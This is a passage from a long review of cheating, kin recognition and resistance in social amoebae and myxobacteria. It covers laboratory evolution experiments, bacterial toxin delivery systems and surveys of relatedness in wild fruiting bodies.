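The same method showed that the *fbxA* mutant, the obligate cheater from the first mutant experiments, took more than its share of spores from matching cells mixed with it at 0 or 4 hours, but not from mismatched ones. When mixed at 16 hours, it made half of the spores with either partner. Two other mutants that cheat in different ways also cheated less late in development. Ho and Shaulsky propose that cells exclude strangers while cells are still becoming either stalk or spore, then accept them once there is little chance left to cheat.

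Late acceptance also protects rare strains. A cell with an uncommon marker seldom meets a match, so without late acceptance it would usually be left out of the body, and common markers would replace rare ones until the variety needed for recognition was lost. Ho and Shaulsky mixed cells with one marker into a large majority with another, at frequencies down to one cell per aggregate of about 100,000. The rare cells first moved to the edge of the mound, but they later rejoined the slug and made as many spores as they did among matching cells. These were normal cells. Ho and Shaulsky tested cheaters only in equal mixtures, so it is still uncertain whether a rare cheater that rejoins late can take advantage of its hosts.

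The timing may explain why the *tgr* genes do not separate wild strains more strongly in laboratory mixtures. *Kin Discrimination in Dictyostelium Social Amoebae* (2016) suggests that slugs may fuse after the strains have sorted, or that laboratory conditions interfere. Gruenheit and colleagues found that strains that sort on soil mostly stop sorting on agar, which supports the second explanation. The two explanations could both be true, and if the second is, mixtures on agar may overstate how often strangers share a body.

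### Two ways for a bacterium to deliver toxins

*M. xanthus* cells also recognise each other through a surface protein called TraA. When two cells with the same or nearly the same TraA touch, they exchange outer-membrane proteins and fats, which can benefit relatives. They can also transfer toxins. A clonemate survives these because it makes the matching immunity proteins, which do not pass between cells. A stranger with a compatible TraA lacks some of these immunity proteins, so the toxins kill it. Velicer (2019) notes that when two strains differ only in one set of toxin and immunity genes, this exchange can cause killing between them and stop their colonies from merging.

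The second method, the type VI secretion system, needs no matching receptor. It is a molecular syringe, related to the tail of a virus that infects bacteria, and it injects toxins into any neighbouring cell. Clonemates again survive because they make the right immunity proteins. *Two reasons to kill* (Kaimer, Weltzer and Wall, 2023) adds a third group of toxins, Rhs proteins, which also act against strangers.

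The difference between clone and stranger is not absolute. Some immunity proteins protect against toxins similar to the ones they evolved with. *Differential crosstalk between toxin-immunity protein homologs divides Myxococcus nonself siblings into close and distant social relatives* reports that this partial protection divides unrelated strains into closer and more distant social relatives. *Physiological Heterogeneity Triggers Sibling Conflict Mediated by the Type VI Secretion System* found conflict within a strain, between siblings in different physiological states.

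### Disabling the injection system

*Aggregative chimeric multicellularity in the absence of lethal kin discrimination* (Weltzer, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much killing contributes to the low spore counts of mixed wild *M. xanthus* strains by disabling the injection system in two distantly related strains. These were DK1622, a standard laboratory strain whose ancestor came from Iowa, and A06, one of the 78 isolates from the small square of German soil. The two strains cannot exchange membrane toxins because their TraA proteins are too different to match, so the injection system was the most likely means of killing. Its machinery is almost identical in the two strains, but of the 16 injected toxins that the researchers identified, only three pairs are nearly the same in both.

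With food available and the injection systems intact, a visible line formed between neighbouring colonies. In equal mixtures, 13.7% of the cells had burst within four hours. By 18 to 24 hours, most of the DK1622 cells had vanished or shrunk into spheres, and A06 dominated. When the researchers disabled the injection system in both strains, the colonies merged, no cells burst and the proportions stayed fairly stable for 24 hours. Restoring the missing gene to A06 let it kill DK1622 again, which confirms that the injection system was responsible, not an accidental change introduced when making the mutant.

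Under starvation, the intact mixtures built few mature fruiting bodies, nearly all of them made only of A06. Both strains also formed spores less efficiently than they did alone, so A06 did not make up for its losses in the fight by producing extra spores. Fiegna and Velicer suggested that a strain might exploit another by killing its cells and eating the remains, but, at least in this pair, A06 killed DK1622 and still did worse than it would have alone.

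The disabled strains built many more bodies, and some contained both strains. Spore production returned to about the level of the pure cultures. DK1622 made nearly as many spores as it did alone, while A06 made somewhat more. Weltzer and colleagues give exploitation as the likely reason for A06's increase. They suggest that A06 may respond to a lower dose of the C-signal, since the two strains' *csgA* genes are almost identical. By the usual test, A06 exploited DK1622, but without measurable harm to it.

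The strains still did not mix completely. The researchers labelled each strain with a different fluorescent colour and measured how much the colours overlapped inside each body. The overlap was high on the first day and fell over the next four as each strain gathered in its own region. Growing colonies also separated into distinct patches, and mixed swarms spread more slowly than pure ones. Weltzer and colleagues do not know the mechanism, but they suspect PilA and PilY1.1, two proteins of the hair-like fibres that the cells use to pull themselves along, because both differ considerably between the strains.

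In this pair, killing explains why bodies contain one strain. Without it, a gentler form of sorting remains, much like sorting in the amoeba. Other pairs may behave differently. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, some strains kept fighting after the researchers disabled both membrane exchange and injection, and stopped only when an Rhs toxin gene was also disrupted. The 2026 experiment shows that killing keeps strangers out of a body, but because it included no defector, it does not measure how much this protects cooperators from cheaters.

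### Incompatibility without selection against cheaters

Exclusion might protect cooperators today without having evolved for that purpose. In *Rapid and widespread de novo evolution of kin discrimination*, Rendueles, Zee and colleagues (2015) examined laboratory populations of *M. xanthus* that had adapted separately to various conditions. Many could no longer merge freely with their common ancestor or with one another, although nobody had selected for this and the populations had not met while evolving. The researchers compare this loss to the way species that live apart can lose the ability to interbreed, because mutations that arose in one have never had to work with those in the other.

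Resistance to cheaters can appear in the same way. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance and limits effects of a defector mutation* (2022) describes mixtures of a *csgA* cheater with cooperators that had evolved apart from it. The mutant could not cheat any of the wild strains, because they harmed it in ways unrelated to its being a cheater. It also could not cheat some laboratory cooperators that had fewer than 20 new mutations and had never encountered a cheater.

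These experiments show that incompatibility can evolve without cheaters, and within months. Separate evolution is a weaker explanation for the proteins specialised for recognition, because accidental changes would be more scattered than the differences found in them. In the *tgr* proteins, 57 highly variable positions cluster at one end of the molecule, a pattern that Gruenheit and colleagues attribute to selection for diversity. In TraA, nearly all the differences between A06 and DK1622 lie in the part that determines which partners match.

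Selection for diversity could still have causes other than cheating, such as the benefit, mentioned earlier, of avoiding partners with whom cells develop badly. In *M. xanthus*, many toxin genes sit in DNA left by viruses that inserted themselves into the genome, and this DNA can move between strains. Weltzer and colleagues report that even nearly identical isolates can be incompatible, and that incompatible pairs carried different stretches of this viral DNA. A newly acquired toxin could spread because it kills competitors for food and space, whether or not any of them cheat. Protection against cheaters would then be a side benefit, though it could still help preserve the trait.

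### What exclusion costs

A06 and DK1622 both lost spores when they fought, and the losses would be largest where strains meet often and in similar numbers. Where each strain occupies its own patch of soil, only cells near the border are affected, and the interior still develops as a clone. That arrangement is probably common, because wild *M. xanthus* bodies consist of near relatives.

The amoebae avoid most of this loss by not killing one another, but sorting leaves them in smaller groups. If two strains supply 50,000 cells each and sort completely, they build two bodies of 50,000 cells instead of one of 100,000. Larger slugs crawl farther, and Ho and Shaulsky list longer migration and better spore dispersal among the benefits of fusing. But mixed slugs travel less well, so fusion helps only when the extra cells make up for this. Two large groups may therefore do better apart, but a few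 hundred cells are too few to build a useful body and may benefit from joining strangers.

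## Laboratory evolution of cheaters and of resistance to them

Keeping strangers out does not protect a strain from a cheater that arises among its own cells. A mixing test can show that such a mutant gets more than its share of spores in one round of fruiting, but not whether it would take over after thirty rounds. To test that, biologists let populations evolve in the laboratory under a fixed routine and compare the descendants with a frozen sample of their ancestor. They can also use this method to see whether cooperators evolve any defence.

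### Thirty-one rounds among strangers

Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox, Strassmann and Queller ran the best-known of these experiments and published it in 2011 as *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity in Dictyostelium*. They started 24 lines of *D. discoideum* from one cell of the laboratory strain AX4. In each round the amoebae ate bacteria, starved and fruited. The researchers then collected the spores, mixed them thoroughly and spread about a million on a fresh plate. They ran 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations. The mixing kept relatedness at any newly mutated gene close to zero, since a new mutant nearly always fed and fruited among cells without the mutation.

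Nineteen of the 24 lines evolved to cheat, taking more than their share of the spores when mixed with the ancestor, according to Walker and colleagues, who later sequenced the lines. (Strassmann and Queller give 18 in a set of lecture slides, *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae*.) On average, 31% of the clones isolated from a line could no longer build a fruiting body alone, and in one line 69% could not. The ancestor had no such clones. The team tested four of the non-fruiting clones against the ancestor, and three cheated it. The more non-fruiters a mixture contained, the fewer spores it made.

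The routine favored cheaters more than soil would, because the researchers moved the spores by hand and a short or weak stalk did no harm. Still, the experiment shows that when cells that are not close relatives always share bodies, mutants that cannot fruit alone spread quickly enough to observe in the laboratory.

### Which genes changed

Walker and colleagues found 38 new single-letter changes in the DNA of the evolved lines, spread over 29 genes. Twenty-eight of the genes had one change each, and *grlG* had ten. *grlG* also had five larger deletions or rearrangements, and 14 of the 24 lines carried some change in it. Four of the ten single-letter changes cut the protein short, and the other six altered it. One gene out of more than 10,000 would very seldom change this often by chance, so altering *grlG* must have helped cells under this routine.

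The gene codes for a receptor in the cell's outer membrane, and nobody is sure what the receptor detects. Changes in the first half of the gene, which codes for the part that binds the signal, were associated with the loss of fruiting. Among clones from the lines with such changes, 55 of 62 non-fruiters carried one, compared with 1 of 27 clones that fruited normally. Changes in the second half were about as common in non-fruiters (37 of 39) as in fruiters (34 of 39). Walker and colleagues suggest that any of the changes may help a cell cheat, but that only those that stop the receptor from binding its signal also tend to stop the cell from fruiting alone.

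They did not test this by altering only *grlG* in a normal strain. Three of the five lines that did not measurably cheat their ancestor also had *grlG* changes, so the gene's link to the loss of fruiting is better supported than its link to cheating. None of the 29 genes was among the 591 that earlier studies had connected, more or less directly, with cheating or conflict in the amoeba. Even *fbxA* was missing from the list.

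Earlier work had suggested that the GrlG receptor detects folic acid, which amoebae follow to find bacteria. Non-fruiting mutants might therefore have spread because they fed better, with cheating as a side effect. To check, Walker and colleagues examined lines of three wild strains from another experiment, which had kept them equally well mixed but moved them to fresh food every 48 hours, before they could fruit. After 30 transfers (roughly 230 generations), none of about 2,000 clones had lost fruiting altogether, though about 3% built misshapen bodies. So non-fruiters do not spread just because they feed well, though the comparison would be stronger if both experiments had used the same strain.

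### Why mutation is too slow in a clone

The 24 lines show what happens at low relatedness. For high relatedness, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues relied on a measured mutation rate and a calculation. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, they grew 90 separate lines, started each new plate from one amoeba picked at random from the line, and never let the cells fruit. Under this treatment, a mutant unable to fruit was at no disadvantage and did not have to outcompete other cells. After almost 1,000 generations, none of the 90 lines had lost the ability to fruit.

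That is about 90,000 cell divisions without a loss. If the true rate were one loss in 30,000 divisions, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so the rate is probably lower. Suppose one cell goes through 20 rounds of division to make a body of about a million cells. Even at one loss in 30,000 divisions, about 0.07% of the cells would be unable to fruit. If they quadrupled their share while the spores formed, they would found fewer than 0.3% of the next bodies, and those bodies would make no spores. In a well-mixed population, the same 0.07% would meet normal cells to exploit again in the next round, and if their ratio to normal cells rose fourfold each round, they would outnumber the normal cells after six rounds.

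The researchers also estimated that a clone could go through 100 or more generations of cell division before such mutants became a serious problem. A human body needs about 45 doublings from one cell and a blue whale about 56, so by this estimate an amoeba colony the size of a whale would still be safe from them. This assumes that the amoeba's mutation rate and the cheaters' advantage would stay the same at that size.

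It also covers only mutants that cannot fruit, so "sufficient" in the 2011 paper's title means sufficient to maintain stalks and spores, not to exclude facultative cheaters.

An experiment on the bread mould *Neurospora crassa* directly made the comparison that the amoeba study replaced with a calculation. The mould grows as a network of threads that can fuse with those of neighbouring colonies, so its bodies can also become mixtures. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) evolved two variants side by side, one able to fuse with other individuals and one unable to. Spore production held up in the lines that could not fuse but fell in every line that could, on average to about a third, because mutants spread that invested less in the shared network and did well when fused with normal neighbours.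 *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites*, a review, also concludes that in fungi cheating mutants spread at low relatedness but not at high. Moulds and amoebae are distant relatives with very different bodies, so the matching results make it less likely that the amoeba result depends on a quirk of AX4.

### Bacteria that lost their social habits

The first long experiment on *M. xanthus* did not involve fruiting. *MyxoEE-1*, a summary on the website of Gregory Velicer's laboratory, describes how 12 populations, all recently descended from one cell, grew in shaken, nutrient-rich broth in 1995 and 1996. Every day for 1,000 generations, or about 150 days, the researchers moved 1% of each population into fresh broth. The cells never starved, so fruiting was useless and they had no opportunity to cheat at it.

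Velicer, Kroos and Lenski (1998), in *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution*, found that most of the 12 populations fruited and formed spores less well than the ancestor. *Rescue of Social Motility Lost during Evolution of Myxococcus xanthus* (Velicer, Lenski and Kroos, 2002) reported that all 12 had also partly or completely lost the ability to move as a group. Mutations in the genes for the cells' hair-like fibres explained at least part of that loss.

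In 2000 the same three researchers mixed the normal ancestor with some of these evolved clones, and with some mutants with known defects, and starved the mixtures. Clones from several of the lines and two of the mutants took more than their share of the spores. The evolved clones could cheat although their lines had never had the chance to. In contrast, Walker's team found that amoeba lines kept from starving did not lose the ability to fruit. The difference may be because the bacteria evolved for over four times as many generations, and bacteria that stopped making social equipment may also have grown faster in broth. Whatever the reason, a population that never needs to fruit can produce strains that would cheat if they met cooperators at the next famine.

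### Takeover, stalemate and collapse

In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003), Fiegna and Velicer took several different cheaters of *M. xanthus* through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth alongside the cooperative strain. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency without doing much damage to the population, and others persisted after it had crashed. Some died out and left the cooperators behind, and some drove the whole population extinct, including themselves.

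Extinction is surprising in one respect. *MyxoEE-1* reports that cheaters in this species beat cooperators when they are rare but lose to them above a threshold frequency, which, according to the summary, "prevents cheats from driving cooperation to extinction". In the illustrative model of amoebae, a cheater always leaves more spores than the cooperators in its own body, however bad that body is. But a bacterial mutant that depends on its partner's signals may do worse than the partner when too few signalling cells are present, as the *csgA* mutant does. Its share can then settle near the threshold even if every body has the same mixture, so this limit on cheating does not need clonal bodies.

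That will be true if the cheater approaches the threshold slowly. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and the ratio of cheaters to cooperators rises tenfold in every cycle that begins below it. Cheaters that start at 1% of the population reach 9%, then 50%, then 91%. The population is then far past the point where it can build bodies, and the next famine may leave too few spores for either strain to recover. A cheater with a weaker advantage would rise slowly to the threshold and stay there. Differences in overshooting would explain why some of Fiegna and Velicer's mixtures crashed and others did not, although the size of a cheater's advantage may not be the only cause. Small populations should also be at more risk than large ones, because a crash that leaves a thousand survivors in a large flask may leave none in a crumb of soil.

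The amoeba lines may have been heading for a similar but slower collapse. None of the 24 died out, but many were making fewer spores by the end.

### When growth matters more than cheating

Two other experiments on *D. discoideum* show that relatedness alone does not predict which cells win. Inglis and colleagues treated each plate of amoebae as if it were one organism, starting with 1% of a non-fruiting cheater among its wild ancestor. The cells either grew outwards from a drop in the middle of the plate or started evenly spread over it. The researchers then took 16 fruiting bodies for the next plate, either from one spot or from a ring around the centre. Growing outwards and taking all the spores from one place both tend to keep relatives together, so both should raise relatedness. Six plates of each combination went through five rounds of growth.

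| How the cells grew | Spores taken from one spot | Spores taken from around the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Outwards from the centre | cheater did not spread | cheater rose on all six plates, and rose most |
| Evenly spread | cheater did not spread | cheater rose on four of six plates |

The top right-hand treatment held the cheater back less well than the one below it, although relatedness alone would predict the opposite. This happened because the cheater also grew slightly faster than its ancestor. Cells that start in the middle of a plate divide many more times before the food runs out, and the faster strain reaches new ground first and blocks the slower one. As a result, the cheater was much more common towards the edge of the plate than at the centre.

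Taking spores from a single spot stopped the cheater even when it grew outwards. Inglis and colleagues are not sure why, but they offer two explanations. A patch full of cheaters has few fruiting bodies, so someone picking 16 from one place may have to take some from a healthier patch. Alternatively, with cheaters at only 1%, sampling a single spot may have missed them, which more plates would settle. Only the first effect would still work against a cheater that had already become common.

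The strain came from a low-relatedness routine like that of Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues, with 12 lines and 15 transfers. The routine yielded nine non-fruiting clones, but only two of them took more than their share of the spores when mixed with the ancestor. In the AX4 lines, by contrast, three of four non-fruiters cheated. Inglis and colleagues starved their mixtures on filters, which prevented growth before fruiting. The seven clones that did not cheat may have spread in the original lines by growing faster, or may have cheated only under other conditions. The number of non-fruiters is therefore only a rough guide to the number of cheaters.

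A related difficulty is that natural strains may win at low relatedness without cheating. In their eight-strain experiment, Saxer and colleagues spread 500 spores on a plate to get high relatedness and 50,000 to get low relatedness. Measured relatedness within fruiting bodies was about 0.82 with 500 spores and 0.31 with 50,000. The three winners at low relatedness were QS49, QS45 and QS14, and QS49 was also the winner at high relatedness. If the three had won by cheating, they should have taken more than their share from the five losing strains. In direct mixtures, each took slightly less than its share, but the shortfall was not significant in three trials per strain.

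Two of the three winners, QS49 and QS14, cheated the third, QS45, each taking more than half of the spores when paired with it. But QS49 also did best in the high-relatedness plates, so cheating did not seem to handicap it when it mostly met its own strain. The three winners made more spores on their own than the losers did, started fruiting earlier, or both. None of this explains why two of them did so much worse at high relatedness than at low. Saxer and colleagues suspect that strains affect one another while they feed, a stage that tests of cheating leave out. They also accept that density might matter, since the sparse plates allowed about 20 divisions a round and the crowded ones about 13.

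These results are compatible with those of Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues, because all eight strains came from the wild and could fruit, and ten rounds gave new mutants little time to spread. The results also show that a strain can gain from low relatedness for reasons unrelated to the stalk.

### Do cooperators evolve resistance?

After 31 rounds of feeding and fruiting, non-fruiters averaged only 31% of the clones in the 24 amoeba lines, fewer than a later experiment on four of the lines would suggest. In that experiment, a group of non-fruiting clones that began as 25% of a mixture with the ancestor made up 66% of the spores after one round, so their ratio to the ancestor rose nearly sixfold. At that rate, a single mutant among a million spores would become the majority in eight rounds. The mutations may have arisen late, the first ones may have given a smaller advantage, non-fruiters may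 gain less when they are common, or the cooperators may have changed.

The easiest way to test whether cooperators can change in this way is to keep the cheater from changing. Khare, Santorelli and colleagues (2009), in *Cheater-resistance is not futile*, exposed a large population of randomly mutated amoebae to the same cheater for four cycles without letting the cheater evolve. Mutants that resisted it became more common, which shows that some mutations protect amoebae against cheating and that selection can favour them. However, a cheater that cannot evolve is easier to resist, and the researchers supplied the mutations in advance. The experiment therefore leaves open whether cooperators in an ordinary population would evolve a defence before cheaters took over, and whether cheaters would then evolve a way round it.

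In *Rapid antagonistic coevolution between strains of the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, Hollis (2012) found that resistance evolved when the cheater was kept from evolving, but he found no evidence of it when cheaters and non-cheaters evolved together. The cheaters might have kept pace with every improvement in their victims, or ten rounds might have been too few.

Levin, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Concurrent coevolution of intra-organismal cheaters and resisters*, favour the second reading and looked for resistance in the lines of Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues, where cheaters and cooperators had both been free to evolve for 31 rounds. They chose four lines in which at least half of the clones were non-fruiters. From each line they pooled 25 non-fruiting clones and, separately, 25 fruiting clones, then mixed the non-fruiters with either the ancestor or the fruiters from the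 same line. Non-fruiters that started at 25% rose to 66% of the spores against the ancestor, but only to 34% against the fruiters from their own line, a rise too small to distinguish from no change.

A second experiment used single clones from the three lines with the clearest resistance, and non-fruiters now made up 75% of the starting cells. Against the ancestor, they rose to an average of about 92% across all six mixtures. Against the evolved fruiters, they gained in four of 12 mixtures, stayed level in two and declined in six. So resistance varied between clones even within a line. Following Khare and colleagues, the researchers call a resister "noble" if it only stops the cheater from gaining and "ignoble" if it takes more than its share in return. Half of the 12 mixtures showed ignoble resistance.

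Levin and colleagues do not know how a clone that still builds stalk could beat one that does not, but a simple count narrows the possibilities. If 25 of 100 cells are non-fruiters that all become spores, and the other 75 supply all 20 stalk cells, the non-fruiters make up 25 of the 80 spores, or 31%. That is close to the 34% seen with the evolved fruiters and far below the 66% seen with the ancestor. Avoiding the stalk cannot by itself explain the 66%, so either many of the ancestor's cells failed to become spores, or the non-fruiters had increased before fruiting began.

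The second possibility matters because Levin and colleagues grew their mixtures on live bacteria for about three days before the bodies formed, while Inglis and colleagues starved theirs at once. Some of the apparent cheating and resistance could therefore be differences in growth. Levin and colleagues argue against adaptation to the laboratory, because the ancestor's lineage had lived in laboratories for over 75 years and had already been through ten rounds of the same routine. They add that the evolved fruiters would have had to adapt faster than the non-fruiters in the same plates. These arguments make a large difference in growth less likely but don't rule it out. Repeating the mixtures with starved cells on filters would show whether growth explains the results.

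It is also uncertain whether cheaters caused the fruiters to evolve resistance. In *M. xanthus*, some laboratory cooperators that had never been exposed to a cheater resisted one anyway, so resistance in the amoebae might also be a by-product of other mutations. Levin and colleagues reply that the evolved fruiters did live among cheaters, where any protection would have helped them, whatever first produced it. That is a fair answer to whether resistance slowed the cheaters down, but showing that cheaters caused it to evolve would require lines that went through the same 31 rounds without cheaters.

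The researchers also considered whether the fruiters had evolved to sort themselves away from the non-fruiters. They saw no sign of this, since plates of mixed cells had uniform, healthy bodies instead of patches of failed ones. They also think 31 rounds is too few for sorting to become much stronger than it is in wild strains.

Together with the sixfold rise each round, their result makes it likely that resistance helps explain why the non-fruiters did not take over. It does not show that resistance would last. Levin and colleagues accept that the lines might still have died out with more time, but suggest that resistance and modest relatedness together might be enough to prevent that. They tested only clones from the end of the experiment, so it is also unknown whether the cheaters had been improving in response. Testing the final fruiters against cheaters frozen at, say, rounds 10 and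 20 would reveal an arms race if the older cheaters did worse than the newer ones.

### Policing and a cheater that reformed

Resistance protects the cell that has it, but policing also removes the cheater's advantage and so can help other cooperators in the same body. *Experimental evolution of selfish policing in social bacteria* (Manhes and Velicer, 2011) reports policing in *M. xanthus*. Manhes and Velicer let a cooperative strain evolve while repeatedly exposing it to a cheater that they kept from evolving. The evolved populations did much better than their ancestor when the cheater was present. They also suppressed the cheater in mixtures that contained vulnerable cooperators, so those mixtures made more spores. Manhes and Velicer call the policing selfish because the evolved cells themselves benefited from it.

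Without the cheater, the same populations did worse than their ancestor. Like sorting that reduces fitness, such a defence should become rarer once it has worked. Because the cheater was not allowed to evolve, the experiment does not show whether the policing would have lasted against a cheater that could adapt to it. It does show that bacteria with no nervous system and no way to recognise individuals can evolve to suppress cheaters, and that doing so can benefit the whole group.

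Cheaters can also evolve into cooperators. Fiegna, Yu, Kadam and Velicer (2006), in *Evolution of an obligate social cheater to a superior cooperator*, describe a strain of *M. xanthus* that arose from an obligate cheater that was free to evolve. The new strain, named Phoenix (PX), could build fruiting bodies and spores by itself. It outcompeted both the cheater it came from and the original cooperator, and the cheater could not exploit it.

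The cheater had picked up 14 mutations while evolving from the original cooperator, according to *Comprehensive mutation identification*. A single further mutation then restored development, producing the strain PX. Yu, Yuan and Velicer traced the mutation's effect in 2010 to a small RNA molecule that normally blocks fruiting while food is plentiful. In the cheater, this RNA also blocked fruiting during starvation, and the new mutation switched it off. PX therefore regained fruiting in a new way, with most of the old damage still there, rather than by returning to the ancestor's genome. Recovery this simple probably depends on what broke, because one mutation can disable an overactive inhibitor more easily than it can restore several lost parts.

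A lineage that evolves obligate cheating can therefore sometimes recover. A mutant like PX has a great advantage when cheaters are so common that few cells can fruit, but by then there may be few cells left in which the mutation could arise. One recovery is too few to show how often this happens, and in the mixtures that Fiegna and Velicer saw go extinct, no recovery came in time.

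## Evidence from wild populations, genomes and comparisons between species

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers' procedure determined which cells met. In soil, cells meet whichever others are nearby when the food runs out, so the importance of those experiments depends on how often wild bodies contain unrelated cells.

### Relatedness inside wild fruiting bodies

Gilbert and colleagues measured this for *D. discoideum* using deer dung, on which the amoebae often fruit. They collected pellets at a biological station in Virginia, put them on plain agar in the laboratory and waited for fruiting bodies, which usually appeared within six days. The cells had reached the dung by themselves before the team collected it, so any mixing of strains was natural.

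The team estimated relatedness in two ways. In one, they analysed the DNA of 88 whole bodies from 25 dung piles, at three stretches so variable that two unrelated clones match at all three only about once in 200 pairs. In 68 bodies (77%) they found one version of each stretch, as expected of a clone. The other 20 had more than one version of at least one stretch. The method does not show each strain's share of a body, so the researchers assumed as many strains as the DNA allowed, in equal shares, which gives the lowest possible estimate. If each of the 20 had contained two strains, average relatedness would be (68 + 20 × 0.5) / 88, or 0.89. Some may have contained more, and the published minimum is 0.86.

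The researchers separately grew about 14 spores from each of 75 other bodies and analysed all 1,039. Sixty-nine bodies (92%) contained one clone, and six contained two or three. Average relatedness was 0.975 across all 75 bodies and 0.68 within the six mixed ones. A body with 80% of its cells from one strain and 20% from another has a relatedness of about 0.68, so one clone probably made up the majority of cells in most mixed bodies.

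The share of mixed bodies was 23% when whole bodies were tested and 8% when single spores were tested. Rare strains probably explain part of the gap, since a sample of 14 spores misses a strain that supplies 5% of them about half the time. But rare strains hardly affect relatedness, which was high by both methods. Nearly all the bodies came from dung, so the figures could differ in leaf litter or in another forest.

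### The missing obligate cheaters

A strain that cannot fruit by itself should not spread when relatedness is 0.86 or more. Gilbert and colleagues tested this prediction by searching for such strains. Biologists usually identify social amoebae in soil samples by the shapes they make as they fruit, so they would discard a strain that made none. The team therefore took spores from wild fruiting bodies, which a successful cheater must have entered, and grew each into its own colony. All 3,316 spores, from 95 bodies, developed normally. The researchers also confirmed that the *fbxA* mutant, an obligate cheater, makes no spores when alone, even on dung.

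The search found no cheaters among 3,316 spores, but spores from the same body are not independent samples. If they were, this result would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one spore in 1,100 carries such a defect. A cheater that lives off other strains can occur only in a mixed body, and just six of the 75 bodies typed spore by spore were mixed, so the search covered few bodies that could contain one. It was a better test for recent mutants, which could turn up in any body alongside the normal cells they came from.

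The result also covers only one species, mostly in one place. Gilbert and colleagues cite an observation from nature, published by Leo Buss in 1982, as a sign that mutant cheaters can threaten fruiting in wild social amoebae.

High relatedness is a good explanation for why the survey found no cheaters, especially since non-fruiting mutants spread within 31 rounds when Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues kept relatedness low. The stalk damage reported in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks* may also contribute. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because both predict that cheaters will be absent. It also could not detect facultative cheaters.

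### How relatives stay together without recognition

Genetically different amoebae often live close together. Gilbert and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.52 for the relatedness of amoebae in 0.2 g of soil, well below the figure for fruiting bodies. The strains therefore separate at a smaller scale before they fruit, which either recognition or ordinary growth could cause.

If an amoeba's daughters don't travel far, one spore produces a patch of clones, and most cells have clonemates as neighbours when they starve. Jahan and colleagues describe a 2016 laboratory experiment in which spores of different strains needed to land only a couple of millimetres apart to produce patches of closely related cells, even though amoebae crawl. The strains mixed more when the spores landed closer together.

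Mixing can be rare even when cells cannot recognise their own clone, as an invented example shows. Suppose each clone fills a square 10 mm across, and each body gathers cells from up to half a millimetre away. Bodies that form more than half a millimetre from an edge are clonal. They form in an inner square 9 mm across, which is 81% of the area, so 19% of bodies are mixed. If the squares are 20 mm across, about 10% are mixed. Both figures lie within the range that Gilbert and colleagues found.

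Growth can also separate strains that start out mixed, a process called genetic demixing. When a colony spreads outwards, only cells near its edge have room to divide. Partly by luck, some leave more descendants there than others, and a strain that loses its place at the edge falls behind. Eventually, single clones occupy long stretches of the edge. Researchers first saw this in bacterial colonies, and in 2012 Buttery and others saw it in *D. discoideum* on agar. Demixing does not inherently favour cooperators, as the fast-growing cheater of Inglis and colleagues shows.

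Clonal patches are less orderly in soil than on agar, and they vary in size. *The biogeography of kin discrimination across microbial neighbourhoods* cites one study that found *D. discoideum* clones covering several metres and another that often found different strains within millimetres of each other. Its own survey covered *M. xanthus* at three wooded sites near Bloomington, Indiana. The researchers compared five variable genes in 147 isolates from 57 fruiting bodies. Relatedness was highest within a body and much lower between bodies a few millimetres apart. The researchers also grew 60 pairs of isolates as neighbouring colonies to see whether they merged. Among isolates a metre or more apart, the chance that two were of the same type was effectively zero.

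The bacteria therefore live in small, adjoining patches of closely related cells, and a cell that moves a few millimetres will often be among other strains. Limited movement could create these patches and killing between strains could keep their borders sharp, but the survey does not show how much each contributes.

### Variation within one family of bacteria

A body made of close relatives can still contain mutants. Wielgoss and colleagues (2019), in *Social genes are selection hotspots in kin groups of a soil microbe*, analysed the genomes of 120 isolates from six wild *M. xanthus* bodies. The isolates from each body descended from a single recent ancestor and differed at only a few sites. Jahan and colleagues attribute these differences to new mutations rather than to unrelated cells joining.

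The researchers estimated the age of these family lines from silent mutations, which change the DNA but not the protein it codes for. These mutations have little effect on the cell, so they accumulate fairly steadily. Lines in the same body had often separated more than 100 generations earlier. If each line had started again from one cell at every famine, so much old variation would not have remained inside one body. Because *M. xanthus* spores germinate together, a mutant line can stay with its relatives from one famine to the next.

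The mutations also tended to occur in the same few genes, which the researchers call selection hotspots. Random mutations would seldom cluster like this, so selection probably favoured changes in those genes. Mutations in the hotspots were associated with changes in social behaviour. Science Trends' *Hooray for social diversification*, an account by the researchers, reports that isolates from one body differed in how many spores they made and how fast they swarmed.

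It is less clear why. An isolate that makes few spores alone might be a cheater, but it might also do some other part of the group's work better, or be adapted to local food. The researchers suggest that varied groups may respond more flexibly to changing conditions. Isolates from one body often help each other in mixtures, which also counts against widespread cheating.

Cells can therefore be closely related on average and still be in conflict over particular genes. Gilbert's team examined only three stretches of DNA, which is enough to detect cells from another strain but not to find new mutations. Wild amoeba bodies may therefore contain similar variation.

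### Looking for past conflict in genomes

If wild strains have exploited one another for a long time, the genes involved may have evolved in an unusual way. To detect this, biologists compare two kinds of mutation, silent ones and ones that change the protein. They count how many variants exist among strains of the species, and how many differences separate the species from a relative. Different histories should leave different patterns:

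| History of the gene | Variation among strains | Difference from a related species |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race: new versions repeatedly replace old ones | low | high, mostly in protein-changing sites |
| Stalemate: several versions persist because each does well when rare | high, mostly in protein-changing sites | not unusually high |
| Weak selection: cells seldom use the gene, so harmful mutations last longer | high, including in silent sites | high, including in silent sites |

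The last row includes silent sites because cells can make proteins more efficiently from some silent versions of a gene than from others. Selection normally removes the less efficient versions, but more slowly when cells rarely use the gene.

Ostrowski, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Genomic Signatures of Cooperation and Conflict in the Social Amoeba*, examined genes linked to cheating in *D. discoideum*. In these genes and the DNA around them, strains varied more than expected and populations differed less from each other. The genes were not unusually different from their counterparts in another species. The researchers took this pattern as a sign of stalemate, in which selection favours a version of a gene when it is rare and so keeps several versions in the population.

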